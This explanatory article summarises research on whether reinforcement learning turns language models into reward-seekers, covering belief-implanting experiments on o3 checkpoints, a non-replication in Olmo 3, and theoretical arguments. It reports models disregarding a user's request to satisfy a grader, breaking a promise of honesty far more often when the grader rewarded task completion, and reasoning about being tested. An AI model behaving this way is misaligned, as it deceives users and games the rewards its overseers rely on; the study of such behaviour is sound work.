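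The researchers give a hand-picked example from a late training checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

Tests like this one, which try to separate possible goals, are unreliable for language models because a model may recognise them as tests. When GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between a grader's preferred coding style and the users', it treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code users would want. It may have cared about users, or it may have expected the real evaluators to reward siding with users.

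Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs about its grader through training rather than in the prompt. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. In another, these preferences are reversed. A language model expanded the descriptions into documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers, with roughly 4,600 about the grader's preference and as many about the users'. The researchers then trained one copy of the model under study on each world's documents and gave both copies the same coding tasks.

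Let *R* be the share of answers that use comprehensions. The effect of the grader's preference is

gap = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers usually reported the gap in log-odds because rates near 0 or 100% have little room to move. The documents described what each authority preferred but not how AI models behaved, so a model could not produce a gap simply by imitating behaviour it had read about.

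The researchers' first attempts used a single authority, which was not enough to identify whom a model was trying to please. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then given it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and used comprehensions. The researchers solved this problem by setting two authorities in conflict. On short Python tasks, the revised method correctly identified whom each of three test models was trying to please. The researchers had deliberately trained these models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership.

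### Siding with the grader during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that developed o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied. In conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the average gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

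A second experiment used a more serious choice than coding style. The model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other version reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
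|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the 9% may be more informative. It suggests that the late checkpoint was honest largely when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents reduced broken promises well below the starting rate, probably because they made the model more likely to think about honesty. Comparing the two versions should mostly remove this shared effect. The late checkpoint also reacted more strongly to the documents, but having learned them better probably doesn't explain this. Better learning should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and the law in the coding experiment, and those gaps changed little. The results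 therefore support the claim that training increased the influence of the grader in particular.

The results from these o3 checkpoints do not show how a released o3 would behave, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model that attends to graders when it writes code may not do so in ordinary conversation.

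Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to reward-hack. Learning one way to exploit graders seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

There is also some evidence from inside newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes between training environments that are easier and harder to exploit. This distinction grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not put into words. Altering the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore affected the model's behaviour, much as the cheese channels did in the maze network.

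### An attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the same method did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The two studies differed in several ways that could matter. The o3 study compared early and late points within a long run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The Olmo study compared the model before and after a whole training stage, which followed supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 may also have been trained with less varied graders, or started with a weaker representation of graders.

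The implanted beliefs are another possible cause. Højmark and colleagues found in early experiments that a model could often recall an implanted belief when asked but fail to use it in a task. They changed their training recipe to correct this, but recall remained low in some environments. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that the model has no tendency to follow the grader's preferences or that it did not use the implanted belief when choosing.

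The forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of Olmo 3 that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The longer-trained version said roughly twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. But a model can notice a test without favouring what the grader wants. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task itself, and a model could do a lot of this reasoning and still do what its user wants.

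The Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking, but it is weak evidence against the o3 finding, which concerned a different model and training run. The Olmo result is also unusually easy to check, because vigji published the code, the documents and every evaluation output, while outsiders cannot repeat the o3 experiment on OpenAI's internal checkpoints.

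### Why separating cases may not remove reward-seeking

A CoinRun agent that heads for the wall loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, but no training task similarly penalises a model for seeking the grader's approval. If the grader scores every answer as the designer would, a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly gives the same answers and earns the same reward as a model that pursues the intended goal. If the grader makes a mistake, the two models may answer differently, but then the reward-seeking model earns more. Højmark and colleagues conclude that simply broadening the training distribution may fail to remove approval-seeking as a proxy goal.

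The argument depends on the model predicting its grader well. Wrong guesses reduce reward, so a model with a poor idea of what graders want may do better by just attempting the task. But further training would tend to correct those guesses, and more capable models should make fewer of them.

Varied training may even favour reward-seeking. Suppose a habit such as mentioning goblins earns 0.1 extra reward in one training environment and nothing elsewhere, while working out what the grader rewards earns an extra 0.02 in every environment. If the model trains only in the first environment, the pressure towards the habit is five times as strong as the pressure towards reward-seeking. Across 100 equally common environments, the habit's average advantage falls to 0.001, so the pressure towards reward-seeking is 20 times as strong as the pressure towards the habit.

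The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is varied enough. The threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of training variety against the starting probability of reward-seeking, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

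Varied training should still work against local habits in a language model, since mentioning a goblin doesn't increase reward in most tasks. The toy model concerns a strategy that increases reward in every task. Its conclusion depends on how much reward a language model gains by thinking about its grader instead of the task, and that gain is likely to be small when the task is clear and the grader is accurate.
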